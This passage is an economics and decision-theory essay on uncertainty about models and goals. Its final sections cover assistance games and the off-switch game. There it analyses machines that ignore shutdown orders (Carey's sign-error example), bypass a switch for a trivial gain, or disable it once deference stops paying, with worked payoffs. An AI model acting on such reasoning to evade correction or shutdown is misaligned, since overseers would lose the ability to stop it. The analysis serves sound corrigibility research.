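Sims also warned that a procedure can commit policymakers to beliefs they would reject if they were stated openly. In the version of Brainard's problem with two possible effects, a bank that averages would choose the full correction only if it gave the weak effect a 75% chance. The bank can then ask whether it believes that figure. Sims saw worst-case calculations as a useful shortcut for finding such beliefs and comparing them with a more careful prior, the probabilities the bank assigns before it looks at the data.

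He also complained that economists were studying minor doubts and ignoring major ones. He thought the exact coefficients of a linear model mattered far less than whether inflation affects output in the long run and whether deflation could escape the central bank's control once interest rates reached zero. The robust-control papers he reviewed all ignored the zero limit, which the Federal Reserve's policy rate almost reached seven years later.

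Sims also showed that models written as deviations from a steady state can miss a large effect of uncertainty. Suppose x in Brainard's problem is normally 10 and is now 11. The full correction would be 11 units, and the best choice is 80% of that, or 8.8. A model written in deviations starts from the normal 10 units and applies the 80% only to the extra unit, which gives 10.8. The response to news is then correct, but the average policy is still 2 units too high.

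Hansen and Sargent's 2004 paper partly answers the complaint about hidden beliefs. It shows that the distorted model is a belief under which the robust policy is optimal, so a policymaker can inspect it. Hansen and Sargent open another paper with a test from the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1952 that a minimax solution is reasonable only if the prior that makes it optimal is reasonable too. Kuester and Wieland (2005), in *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, applied this kind of test to four models in use at the European Central Bank. They found that a worst-case policy across the models reduced expected performance only moderately. The prior that would justify the policy put heavy weight on a single model.

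Much of Sims's argument still holds under this answer, because someone has to judge whether the belief is sensible. The remaining dispute is whether a policymaker can state a prior at all. Onatski and Stock thought it impractical for models with many parameters. Giving every value equal probability doesn't help, since the result depends on how one writes the parameters, and a policymaker may also fear a breakdown whose source she can't identify. Giordani and Söderlind doubted that anyone could even list all the possible models. On practicality, Sims replied that Rudebusch had already used explicit probabilities in models as large as those in the robust-control papers.

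Sims's charge about neglected doubts was harder to answer. Levin and Williams partly answered it by comparing models that differ in how people form expectations. But all three of their models assume that monetary policy has no long-run effect on output, so the comparison leaves out one of the two questions Sims thought most important.

### A known loss function

Sims included the loss function among the things these papers took for granted. They treated output above its normal level as just as bad as output below it, which he thought was far from certain.

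Some of the exercises varied the weights in the loss function. In a simplified model, Onatski and Stock shifted the weight from entirely on output to entirely on inflation. When the only doubt concerned output's effect on inflation, the rule that was optimal without model doubt tolerated errors as large as any rule could, whatever the weights. Their results for errors that change over time don't depend on the weights, because they concern only whether the economy stays stable.

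Levin and Williams tried twelve combinations of the weights λ and φ because economists disagreed about the right values. With φ at 0.5, raising λ from 0 to 2 raised the averaging rule's response to the output gap from 0.3 to 1.6. In each calculation, however, the bank knew its weights and used the same ones in every model. Levin and Williams suggest imagining a policy committee whose members have the same goals but believe in different models. They did not study disagreement about goals among members who share a model.

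We can calculate from the reported variances how much a wrong weight would raise the bank's loss. Suppose the bank uses the averaging rule for λ = 0 when the correct value is 1, with φ at 0.5 throughout. Its average loss across the three models is about 31, nearly twice the 16 it would have with the right weight. The opposite mistake raises the average loss by a little over half. Some mistakes about models were worse because they made the economy unstable, but a bank would notice the instability.

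A bank that thought λ was equally likely to be 0 or 2 could use the average, λ = 1, as with the autopilot's weight on effort. This would raise its average loss by about 5% if the right value were 2, and by more than 50% if it were 0.

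## When doubt about the model looks like a change of goal

A central bank that guards against model error may raise interest rates sharply when inflation rises, and so may a bank that dislikes inflation more than others do. An observer who sees only the interest rate can't easily tell which bank she is watching. In some economic models, a person who doubts the model and a person with a different goal make identical choices, so it takes further evidence to tell them apart.

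### Doubt or dislike of risk

The exponential formula behind multiplier preferences, V = −θ log E[exp(−u/θ)], is older than Hansen and Sargent's use of it. QuantEcon's online lecture *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* traces it to risk-sensitive control, which David Jacobson began in 1973 and Peter Whittle extended. A risk-sensitive decision-maker trusts the model completely but dislikes variation in utility itself, beyond any risk aversion already in the utility function.

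An approximation makes this reading easier to see. Let d be the difference between utility and its mean. When d is small compared with θ, exp(−d/θ) is roughly 1 − d/θ + d²/(2θ²). The middle term averages to zero, so the average is 1 + Var(u)/(2θ²). Taking the logarithm, multiplying by −θ and restoring the mean gives

V ≈ E[u] − Var(u)/(2θ)

For the even-odds gamble on 0 or 1 with θ = 1, the formula gives 0.375, and the exact value is 0.380. At θ = 0.1 it gives −0.75, though the exact value is 0.07. If utility follows a normal distribution, the formula is exact for every θ.

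Suppose utility is normal with mean 10 and variance 4, and θ is 8. Both agents value this prospect at 9.75. The risk-sensitive agent subtracts 0.25 because she dislikes the variance. The agent who doubts the model imagines an opponent who lowers the mean to 9.5 and incurs a penalty of 0.25, which is added back to the value. θ describes what the first agent wants and how far the second distrusts the model. QuantEcon notes that the two problems also have the same decision rule over time. Economists have used both readings. Thomas Tallarini, who wrote with Hansen and Sargent in 1999, interpreted the formula as extra risk aversion in his own 2000 paper.

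If every probability comes from the same doubtful model, no choice can distinguish the agent who doubts only the model from the risk-sensitive agent, but a gamble on a coin whose odds nobody doubts can. With θ = 1, both agents value a gamble on 0 or 1 at 0.38 when its even odds come from the model. When a trusted coin decides the gamble, the risk-sensitive agent still values it at 0.38, but the agent who doubts only the model values it at 0.50 because the opponent has nothing to distort. Ellsberg's two urns offer the same contrast between known and unknown odds.

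An economist working from national consumption figures can't test people with a coin and an urn, as an experimenter can. The economist has to look for other situations in which people trust the odds, as they do with a coin.

### Doubt or patience

The discount factor β is also part of the objective. It measures how much a person values utility next period relative to utility now, so a more patient person has a higher β. *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* (Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini, 1999), the basis for the QuantEcon lecture, showed that doubt about future income can be mistaken for a different β. The paper used a permanent-income model, in which a household bases its consumption on its expected long-run income and saves most of a temporary windfall.

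A simple version leaves out the habits in their model. Let m be the gap between the consumption a household would ideally like and what it actually consumes, so that utility is −m². Each unit saved returns R units next period. A household that trusts its model saves up to the point where

m = β R E[m′]

Here m′ is next period's gap. If βR = 1, the household expects the gap to stay the same, and only news about income changes it:

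m′ = m + α w

The shock w is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and α measures how strongly consumption responds to it.

Now take a second household that doubts its income model and has a different discount factor, β̂. Its opponent shifts the mean of w by v, making future income look worse. In the worst case, the household expects the gap to grow from m to ζm, with ζ above 1, which gives it a reason to save more. Its saving condition is m = β̂Rζm, which the old plan satisfies if β̂ζ = β. To choose the same consumption plan as the first household, the second must therefore be less patient, so that its impatience cancels the effect of its doubt on saving.

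The size of ζ comes from the opponent's problem. Let P be the discounted loss from a squared gap of 1, counted from the period in which it occurs. The opponent chooses v to maximize

P(m + αv)² − θv²/2

The best choice gives ζ = 1/(1 − 2Pα²/θ), and the maximum is Pζm². Adding this period's loss to next period's gives P = 1 + β̂ζP. Since β̂ζ = β, P is simply 1/(1 − β). Substituting back gives all the equivalent pairs:

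β̂ = β [1 − 2α² / (θ(1 − β))]

QuantEcon's *Robust Consumption Smoothing and Precautionary Savings* works through an example with β = 0.95. Permanent shocks to income have a standard deviation of 0.15 and temporary ones 0.30. Consumption changes by the full amount of a permanent shock but by only 5% of a temporary one, so α² is about 0.0227. At θ = 40, ζ is 1.023 and β̂ is 0.928. A household that doubts its model and has a discount factor of 0.928 therefore consumes and saves exactly like one that trusts its model and has a discount factor of 0.95.

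Doubt about the model acts like extra patience because it makes a household save more. With a discount factor of 0.95, the doubting household would have saved more than the trusting one, which would have needed a factor above 0.95 to match it. In this result, the doubting household has a lower discount factor, which cancels the extra saving. Summaries often describe a concern for robustness as equivalent to a lower discount factor, or to more impatience, which reverses the direction of the effect.

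Doubt and heavier discounting can offset each other only up to a point. In the example, the opponent's problem has no solution if θ falls below about 18. At that limit β̂ equals β², or about 0.90, so the household that doubts its model discounts the future roughly twice as heavily as the one that trusts it.

Hansen and colleagues estimated the full model, with habits, from quarterly US data for 1970 to 1996. They measured consumption as spending on nondurable goods and services, and investment as spending on durable goods plus gross private investment. Imposing βR = 1, they estimated a quarterly discount factor of 0.9971, which corresponds to a real interest rate of 2.5% a year after an adjustment for growth. This estimate assumes a household with no doubts. By QuantEcon's formula for the limit, any discount factor down to about 0.9942 fits the same data equally well if the household also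 has the right amount of doubt. Hansen, Sargent and Wang (2002), in *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing with Filtering*, describe these pairs of discount factor and doubt as a ridge in the likelihood function, which measures how well each set of parameters fits the data.

If someone convinced both households that their income model was correct, the trusting household would change nothing. The doubting one would lose its reason for the extra saving but keep its lower discount factor, so it would consume more and save less. Asking a household what it would do in that case would help distinguish the two, provided it can answer.

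A longer run of data might have a similar effect. In QuantEcon's example, with θ of about 30, a statistician choosing between the baseline and worst-case models would pick the wrong one 33% of the time with 40 observations, but only 2% of the time with 160. A household whose doubts respond to evidence should by then worry less about that worst case and save less, while an equally informed household that had trusted the model all along should not. This prediction depends on tying θ to the available data, as Hansen and Sargent recommend, and multiplier preferences with a fixed θ don't imply it.

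### What asset prices add

Economists can use asset prices to separate doubt from patience without waiting for new data. Both households in the example would give up 0.95 units today for a safe bond that pays 1 unit next period. The doubting household discounts the future more heavily, but it also expects to need the money more, and the two effects cancel. They don't cancel for a risky asset, because a lower discount factor reduces the value of every payoff next period in the same proportion, while doubt shifts probability from good outcomes to bad ones. That shift lowers the value of an asset that pays off mainly in good times and raises the value of insurance.

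The size of the difference depends on the market price of risk, the most extra return investors can earn per unit of standard deviation. Suppose both households are 1 unit short of their ideal consumption. Each standard deviation of bad news about income raises the trusting household's marginal utility by about 15%, so its market price of risk is 0.15. The doubting household also shifts the mean of the income shock by 0.15 standard deviations in the worst case. Its market price of risk is about 0.31, about twice as high, although it saves exactly the same amount.

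Hansen and colleagues used this difference by first estimating the model from consumption and investment, then using asset prices to choose among the pairs on the ridge. US shares have returned more than standard models predict, which economists call the equity premium puzzle. A small doubt about the model can help substantially to explain this, because shifting the mean of a shock by a tenth of its standard deviation raises the market price of risk by about 0.10.

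The answer also depends on what the economist assumes the household can observe. Hansen, Sargent and Wang studied a household that sees its total income but not which part is permanent, and they expected this confusion to raise the price of uncertainty. When they held constant the difficulty of telling the baseline model from the worst-case model, they found little additional effect. They suspected that their measure didn't properly penalize the more complicated model such a household needs, and they weren't ready to give up the idea.

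Asset prices alone still don't resolve the first ambiguity. A risk-sensitive household with the same θ and the same lower discount factor would price every asset in the model exactly as the doubting household does. So the high price of risk could reflect an intense dislike of risk instead of doubt about the economy.

In 2003, Robert Lucas gave a reason to look beyond that explanation. In a passage that opens QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, he wrote that nobody had found risk aversion parameters of 50 or 100 in how people diversify their portfolios, the insurance deductibles they choose, the wages risky jobs pay or the revenues of state lotteries. A general dislike of risk should appear in all of these markets, but doubt about the economy's long-run growth need not, because it has little to do with risks such as whether a lottery ticket wins.

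This comparison is cleanest with lotteries, because their odds are published. Someone choosing an insurance deductible or a risky career may also be unsure of the odds, and would then look more risk-averse than she is. The evidence from other markets therefore counts against a strong, general dislike of risk, but doesn't measure how much doubt people have about the economy.

Hansen and Sargent later suggested that the market price of uncertainty can also vary over time. In their model, it changes because of an investor's doubts about the size and persistence of growth. A fixed taste for risk in a simple model would not produce the same movements, though an economist could also let tastes change.

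### A taste that corrects a wrong model

Households on the ridge differ in their goals and beliefs but act alike. Michael Cohen and Robert Axelrod described a case in *Coping with Complexity* (1984) where giving someone the wrong goal improves her results because her model is also wrong.

A factory manager chooses an amount of labour, L, and wants to maximize output. The true relationship is

output = bL − L² + c

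If b = 10 and c = −8, the factory loses 8 units of output whatever the manager does. Output peaks at 17, with 5 units of labour. The manager doesn't know about the fixed loss. She believes output is kL − L², and after each period she picks the value of k that fits what she has just observed.

Suppose she happens to start at the best level, 5. Output is 17, so she concludes that k is 8.4. Under her model, the best choice is now 4.2 units of labour, with a predicted output of 17.64. She gets 16.36 instead, lowers k to about 8.1, and cuts labour again. She settles at 4 units of labour with k equal to 8, where predicted and actual output are both 16.

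The designer of the autopilot in the first example could detect a wrong model from the next altimeter reading. The manager can't, because she has fitted her model to the only point at which she operates. She would have to experiment, for example by hiring a fifth unit of labour. Her model would predict a fall in output to 15, but output would rise to 17.

Now suppose the manager also comes to value labour for its own sake, at 1.6 units of output per unit of labour, perhaps because she enjoys running a bigger workforce. She then settles at 5 units of labour and an output of 17. Her model, with k at 8.4, is still wrong and still predicts output correctly where she operates, but her distorted goal now makes up for the fixed loss that the model leaves out.

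| What the manager wants | What she believes | Labour | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output only | Wrong model | 4 | 16 |
| Output only | True relationship | 5 | 17 |
| Output plus 1.6 per unit of labour | Wrong model | 5 | 17 |
| Output plus 1.6 per unit of labour | True relationship | 5.8 | 16.36 |

Correcting her model helps if she wants only output, but lowers output if she has the added taste. Someone trying to improve the factory therefore can't judge her model and her goal separately.

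An outsider could also interpret her behaviour in two ways. If he sees her using 5 units of labour and assumes that she knows the true relationship, he will conclude that she cares only about output. If he knows what she believes, he will conclude that she likes labour for its own sake. Telling her about the fixed loss would show which conclusion is right, because a manager who wanted only output would stay at 5, while one who also liked labour would move to 5.8.

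A taste that improves decisions in one factory can worsen them in another. If there were no fixed loss, her simple model would be correct, and without the taste she would choose 5 units of labour and produce the maximum output of 25. With the taste, she would choose 5.8 and produce about 24.4. The right taste is 8/5, the fixed loss divided by the best amount of labour, so anyone who calculated it would already know what her model leaves out and could tell her. But an owner could also find it by trying different bonuses for hiring and comparing output, without learning why a bonus worked.

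Two years earlier, control engineers had made the opposite substitution by writing performance goals as fictitious uncertainty about the plant. This leaves the real goal unchanged, whereas the manager with the added taste would sincerely say that she wants more labour than output alone would justify.

### Loss functions derived from the model

The problem takes another form in central banking, where the model of the economy can determine the weights in the loss function. Levin and Williams gave the bank the same weights in all three of their models. Walsh (2005) questioned this practice in *Endogenous objectives and the evaluation of targeting rules for monetary policy*. He observed that studies testing a policy across models usually choose the loss function independently of the model, but that in many recent models a change in the economy's structure also changes the objective.

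The link comes from models that begin with the decisions of households and firms. Levin, Onatski and colleagues (2006), in *Monetary Policy under Uncertainty in Micro-Founded Macroeconometric Models*, credit two 1997 papers, one by Marvin Goodfriend and Robert King and the other by Julio Rotemberg and Michael Woodford, with a central role in starting this research. In these models, the economist specifies what households value, and how much inflation harms them then follows from how the economy works.

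In a standard version, firms can't all change their prices at once. When inflation moves, those that haven't adjusted charge out-of-date prices, and households buy too much of some goods and too little of others. The loss is approximately proportional to

inflation² + (κ/ε) × output gap²

Here κ is the effect of the output gap on inflation, and ε measures how readily buyers switch between goods when relative prices change. If firms keep prices fixed for longer, κ falls, and so does the weight on output relative to inflation.

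Suppose ε is 6. With plausible values for the rest of the model, κ is 1/12 if 25% of firms change their prices each quarter and 1/2 if 50% do. The weight on output is then 1/72 in the first case and six times as high, 1/12, in the second. How often firms change their prices is a fact about the economy, but a bank that is unsure of it is also unsure how much to care about output.

Suppose a one-off shock adds 1 point to inflation this quarter. If 25% of firms change prices, the best response is to lower output to 4% below its normal level. If half of them do, the best response is to lower it to 1.5% below normal. A bank that corrected κ but kept the old weight of 1/72 would lower output to 1.9% below normal, and its loss would be about a fifth higher than necessary, because the change in firms' pricing also affects the bank's objective.

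Levin and colleagues studied the problem in a larger model that they estimated from postwar US data. They found that a simple rule for stabilizing wage inflation came close to the policy that maximizes household welfare. The rule also performed well when they varied the model's parameters and the kinds of shock. So a central bank can sometimes find a policy that works under many versions of the model, even though each version implies a somewhat different loss function.

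But Levin and colleagues also found that the best policy was very sensitive to how the model described wage contracts. A central bank that doesn't know how employers and workers set wages may therefore be unsure which variables to stabilize, even if it is certain of its final goal, the welfare of households.

For doubts of this kind, the useful evidence is often about the economy. Data on how often firms change their prices can help determine the weight on inflation. Asking households for that weight would be less useful, because much of inflation's harm comes from distorted relative prices, which they may not notice. Households might be better able to say how much extra income they would want to work another hour, or how willing they are to wait for income.

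Those tastes are parameters of the model too, and economists often estimate them from the same data as the parameters that describe firms. If the estimates are uncertain, the bank is unsure what households want as well as how the economy works, although both kinds of doubt enter its calculations as uncertain coefficients.

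## Treating the goal as an unknown to be learned

A decision-maker who is unsure of her goal can treat it the way an engineer treats an unknown coefficient. She lists the possible goals, gives each a probability, and updates those probabilities as evidence comes in. Whether this changes her decision depends largely on whether she can get any evidence before she has to act.

### One choice, two possible goals

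Take three options and two goals, each equally likely to be the right one:

| Option | Score under goal 1 | Score under goal 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Averaging picks C, although C isn't the best option under either goal. But someone certain of a single goal that scored the options 5, 5 and 6 would pick C too, and this holds in general. Let goal i have probability pᵢ and utility function uᵢ, and let action a lead to outcome x with probability P(x|a). The expected utility of a is

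Σᵢ pᵢ Σₓ P(x|a) uᵢ(x) = Σₓ P(x|a) [ Σᵢ pᵢ uᵢ(x) ]

The bracket on the right is a single fixed utility function, the average of the candidates, so doubt about the goal affects a one-off choice only through that average. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) note in *The Off-Switch Game* that the same is true of a long series of choices, provided the agent can't learn more about the goal along the way.

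If she can find out which goal is right before choosing, for a deduction of 1 point, she can pick A or B accordingly. She scores 10 under either goal, which leaves 9 after the deduction. Without the information, the best average she can get is 6, so the information is worth up to 4 points. Someone certain of the average goal would decline it, because she would think she had nothing to learn.

Asking is worth less when the answer is less reliable. If the answer is right 80% of the time, acting on it gives an expected score of 8, or 7 after subtracting the point she loses by asking. If it is right less than 70% of the time, she is better off taking C without asking. Being unsure of her goal is also not enough to make asking worthwhile. If a fourth option scored 9.5 under both goals, she would be just as unsure, but learning her goal would gain her only half a point, which is less than she would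 lose by asking.

### The units of a goal

Multiplying all of goal 2's scores by three gives B 30, C 18 and A 0 under that goal. This doesn't change how the options, or any gambles on them, rank under goal 2. But the averages are now 5 for A, 15 for B and 12 for C, so B is best. C has the highest average only if the multiplier is between two-thirds and one and a half.

Utility theory offers no way to choose the multiplier. A person's choices under a given goal determine her utility function except for its zero point and its unit. The zero point doesn't affect which option she picks, since adding a constant to all of a goal's scores changes every option's average by the same amount. But the unit matters, because tripling goal 2's scores has the same effect on the choice as raising its probability from 50% to 75%. An observer who sees her pick B therefore can't tell whether she thinks goal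 2 is likelier or gives it more weight.

Someone who doubts only her model avoids this problem, because she scores the outcomes with the same utility function whichever model is true.

Leigh Tesfatsion ran into a version of the problem when she tried to update utilities directly. The rule in Tesfatsion (1976), *"Bayes' Theorem" for Utility*, updates each policy's score by adding the utility the policy would have earned from what just happened. She proved that rescaling every period's utilities in the same way leaves the best policies unchanged, but rescaling them differently from one period to the next may not. She advised fixing the zero point and the unit in the first period and keeping them. This works for one person with one set of utilities, but two rival goals have no shared first period in which to fix a unit.

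### Adaptive utility

Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot introduced adaptive utility, a theory of learning one's own preferences, in 1975. Cyert and DeGroot (1987) complain in *Adaptive Utility* that standard decision theory lets people revise their probabilities after getting new information, but not their utilities.

The theory attracted little further work until Houlding examined its foundations in a Durham doctoral thesis, *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility* (2008). In one of Houlding's examples, a woman choosing fruit for lunch has often eaten apples but never a banana. Suppose an apple is worth 1 to her, and a banana is worth 1.5 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 otherwise, or 0.9 on average. For a single lunch, she should choose the apple. But if she has three lunches ahead and will know after one banana whether she likes them, she should start with the banana. She expects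 0.9 from it, then 3 from two more bananas if she likes them or 2 from two apples if she doesn't. Her expected total is 3.3, compared with 3 from three apples.

A similar calculation can justify delaying an irreversible step. Houlding considers an owner who has three chances to replace an unreliable machine and isn't sure how much its failures bother her. If she acted throughout on her average estimate of her preferences, she would replace the machine at once, for an expected utility of −1.5. Keeping it for one period lets her learn how much the failures bother her, and raises the expected utility to −1.42.

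Some evidence suggests that people shop this way. Houlding describes a study by Tülin Erdem and Michael Keane of detergent purchases by 3,000 US households over three years. A model in which households try unfamiliar brands partly to learn about them fitted the data slightly better than one in which they always buy what seems best at the moment. But the households might have been learning how well a detergent cleans, which is more a fact about the product than about their tastes.

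Cyert and DeGroot also thought their theory could explain why people's choices sometimes fit no fixed utility function, as in the Allais paradox. Houlding doubts this, because the explanation would require people to learn about their tastes merely from being offered two gambles.

Houlding justifies averaging over possible tastes by applying a standard set of axioms twice. The first application gives a utility function for each possible taste. The second treats these utilities as prizes in a further gamble on which taste is the true one. If the decision-maker accepts the axioms at both stages, and the utilities are in comparable units, she should choose the option with the highest average utility.

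The units come from a thought experiment. The decision-maker considers pairs of an outcome and a taste, such as "getting a banana when I turn out to love bananas". She gives the best pair a value of 1 and the worst a value of 0. The value of any other pair is the lowest chance of getting the best pair, rather than the worst, that she would accept in exchange for it. In the three-option example, let the best pair be getting B when goal 2 is right. If she would swap getting A when goal 1 is right for a one-in-three chance of that best pair, then goal 2's scores should be three times as large as goal 1's, and she should choose B.

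Craig Boutilier had earlier fixed the units by assuming that every possible utility function has the same best outcome and the same worst outcome. This assumption fails in the cases where the doubt matters most, such as A against B, where each option is best under one goal and worst under the other. Houlding's method handles these cases, but it relies on gambles that nobody could play, since a person can't choose which taste she will turn out to have. The axiom of completeness also becomes demanding, because she must now rank every pair of outcome and taste against every other, a task Houlding admits is "far from trivial". Someone who refused to make such comparisons might be left without a full ranking of her options.

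Doubt about goals can also reduce the value of learning about the world. In another of Houlding's examples, two options lead to two prizes, but the decision-maker doesn't know which option leads to which, and she may not know which prize she wants. The prize she wants is worth 1 and the other 0. If she is certain of her taste, learning where the prizes are raises her expected utility from 0.5 to 1. If she thinks either taste equally likely, that information is worthless until she learns something about which prize she wants.

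The effect can also go the other way. Suppose she values both prizes at 1 under one taste, and at 0 and 2 under the other. Learning where the prizes are is then worth 1 minus the probability of the first taste, so the information loses value as she becomes more certain that she doesn't care which prize she gets.

In 1979 David Kreps approached the subject through a preference for flexibility, considering someone who chooses a menu today and an item from it later. If she expects to know by then which goal in the first table is right, a menu with both A and B is worth 10 to her, though A alone or B alone is worth 5. Someone already sure of her goal would value a menu no more than its best item. Kreps gave axioms under which a person ranks menus as if she scored the best item on each menu under each of her possible future tastes and added up the scores. But her choices among menus don't show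 how likely she thinks each taste is separately from how strongly she would feel it, so the problem of units remains.

### An assistant that doesn't know the goal

An assistant has more reason to be unsure of a person's goal than the person does. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues proposed a model of this situation called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring an objective from someone's behaviour, and in the cooperative version the person and the machine act together.

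In an assistance game, the person and the assistant take actions in the same environment and receive the same reward,

R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

Here s is the state, aᴴ the person's action and aᴿ the assistant's. The parameter θ describes the goal, which only the person knows. The assistant starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as the person acts. Because the two share a reward, the person has a reason to act in ways that reveal the goal, and the assistant has a reason to ask, watch or wait.

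If the designer fixes a model of how the person behaves for each θ, the game becomes a planning problem for the assistant alone. Such problems are still very hard because the plan must cover every belief the assistant could form. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) points out that finding the best pair of strategies is intractable in general, even though the players want the same thing.

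### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a much smaller game to study whether a machine would let a person stop it. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to decide whether to allow it.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once gives 2 on average, and switching off gives 0. If the machine waits and the person knows the action's value, she allows it when it is worth +10 and stops it otherwise, so waiting gives 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. This is 4 more than acting at once, and the difference is the average loss she prevents.

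A machine certain that the action was worth 2 would gain nothing by waiting, because it would lose 2 if stopped. It would also gain nothing if something unrelated to the goal, such as lightning, operated the switch. Waiting helps only because the person's decision carries information about the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that, if the person always decides correctly, the advantage of waiting is the smaller of two amounts, the average loss she prevents and the average gain she lets through. Here these are 4 and 6, so the advantage is 4. The advantage is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

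If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting gives 6 − 10e. At an error rate of 10% it gives 5, and at 40% it gives 2, no better than acting. More generally, if the machine gives the action a probability q above one half of being good, the advantage of waiting is

10 × (1 − q − e)

So the machine waits only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the action is to be bad:

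| Machine's probability that the action is good | Person never wrong | Wrong 10% of the time | Wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

A machine that is 95% confident would therefore override a person who is right nine times out of ten. Sometimes the designer wants this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

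They also derive the advantage when the machine's belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

advantage = σ² × (average responsiveness of the person) − |μ| × (probability of a correction)

Responsiveness is how quickly the chance that the person allows the action rises with the action's value. A correction is a decision by her that overrules the machine's best guess. If the machine's belief about the value has a mean of 2 and the person is never wrong, the advantage of letting her decide is about 3.1 at a standard deviation of 10, about 1.2 at 5, and less than 0.01 at 1. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumption of a normal distribution and allows any beliefs and any pattern of human error. It finds that five statistics are enough to determine the machine's choice.

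A machine designed to be permanently unsure would keep asking the person even when it would do better to act. Suppose the evidence supports a 95% chance that an action is good, and each request takes 1 point off the result for the person's time and attention. Acting gives 9, and asking gives 9.5 − 1 = 8.5. A machine built to believe the chance is only 60% would still ask, and lose half a point each time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the loss grows when the machine has more actions to choose from. They conclude that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, also study the burden of sending messages. They confirm that the machine will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's utility.

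Even a rational person is sometimes the wrong one to ask, because she may lack information that the machine has. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a person wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the machine has information about which version its code suits. The two versions are equally likely, and so are the two kinds of code. Code for version 2.0 crashes version 1.0, which counts as a loss of 5.

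Suppose also that working code is worth 4 and that old code does nothing on the new system. If the machine always asks, the person refuses on version 1.0, where the risk of a crash is too high, and agrees on version 2.0, so the average result is 1. The machine does better by running old code without asking and asking only about modern code. The person can then infer from a request that the code is modern, and the average rises to 2. Here the machine bypasses the person for her own benefit. If it could tell her which version the code suits whenever it asked, always asking would work equally well.

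### Wrong priors and fully updated machines

The case for waiting depends on the machine having reasonable probabilities. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) shows what can happen when it doesn't. In his example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 in half of cases and −50 in the rest. The person knows which case holds and tells the machine what to do. But one machine in ten has a sign error in its reward function and calculates +54 instead of −50.

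The faulty machine is unsure which case it is in, and it learns from the person's orders as the theory recommends. But its own calculation favours the risky action in both cases, so it takes that action whatever she says, including when she orders it to shut down. Even if she always gives the best orders, the average result over all machines is about −1.

Carey then considers remedies. If the designer hard-codes obedience to the shutdown order, the person can order the safe action every time and stop any machine that disobeys, which yields an average of 0.9. This works until the machine finds a way to avoid the states in which she can stop it. The designer could add a large reward for shutting down, but then the healthy machines shut down too. Giving the machine exactly the reward it would have received by carrying on leaves it nearly indifferent, so a trivial benefit from bypassing the switch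 is enough to make it do so. Carey prefers a switch that depends on one small, verified piece of code to one that depends on the whole prior being right.

A milder mistake, too much confidence in the wrong goal, can also leave a person unable to correct a machine. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a person and a robot take turns to stack blocks. The person wants a shape that requires the next block at the side. The robot thinks she probably wants an L, for which the next block could go at the side or on top. She puts her block at the side. The robot assumes that someone who wanted the L would have done this half the time, so if it began with a probability b for her true goal, it now has

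2b / (1 + b)

If b is 0.3, this is 0.46, and the robot completes the L. She cannot stop the robot if b is below a third.

To fix this, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a robot that treats her action as a message. A person who wanted the L could have made that clear by putting the block on top. She didn't, so the robot infers that she probably wants the other shape. They prove that, for a certain class of games, one round of this reasoning lets the person convey any goal on the robot's list, whatever the robot believed at first. But if b were exactly zero, no evidence could raise it.

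Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives a comic example of an AI whose list of possible goals leaves out the true one. The AI is sure that people want the universe full of paperclips and unsure only about their favourite colour. It has good reason to ask about the colour, but no answer will make it reconsider the paperclips.

The article is about a dispute between Russell's centre at Berkeley and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Eliezer Yudkowsky works. The institute's objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference, is that a machine waits for the person only while she has information about the goal that it lacks. It can get that information by watching her, and then it has no reason to wait, as the table shows when the machine's probability approaches 1.

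The machine might not even wait until then. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that in their game the person's decision is the only source of information about the goal. With another source, the machine might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. Suppose the person is wrong 10% of the time, so that waiting gives 5. If the machine can find out the action's true value by other means, and doing so lowers the payoff by 0.5, disabling the switch gives 5.5.

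Defenders of the approach reply that nobody needs to stop a machine that has correctly learned what people want. If it has learned the wrong thing, the fault is in its prior or its model of the person, and designers should fix those. Critics answer that they wanted an off switch because they expect such faults. Both sides can accept the mathematical result that uncertainty gives a machine a reason to defer while it is learning, and that this reason disappears once it has finished learning, whether or not it has learned the right goal. People's goals may also change, as March suggested with his second guess, and a machine that allowed for this would always have something left to learn. But the designer would have to build that possibility into the prior too.

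### Probing a plant and asking a person

Engineers studied how to act in order to learn long before assistance games existed. Around 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum coined the term "dual control" for problems in which each command both steers an unknown plant and provides evidence about it, two purposes that can conflict.

The aircraft described earlier climbs either 5 or 15 metres per degree, with equal odds, in gusts with a standard deviation of 20 metres. After a one-degree command, a gust can easily hide the 10-metre difference, and someone who guessed the aircraft's type from the next altimeter reading would be wrong about 40% of the time. A four-degree command would reduce that to 16%. The best command for a single correction is 4.4 degrees, but if many corrections lie ahead, a larger early command may be worthwhile because it reveals more about how the aircraft responds.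 The policy-maker in Edward Prescott's 1972 workshop paper has the same problem.

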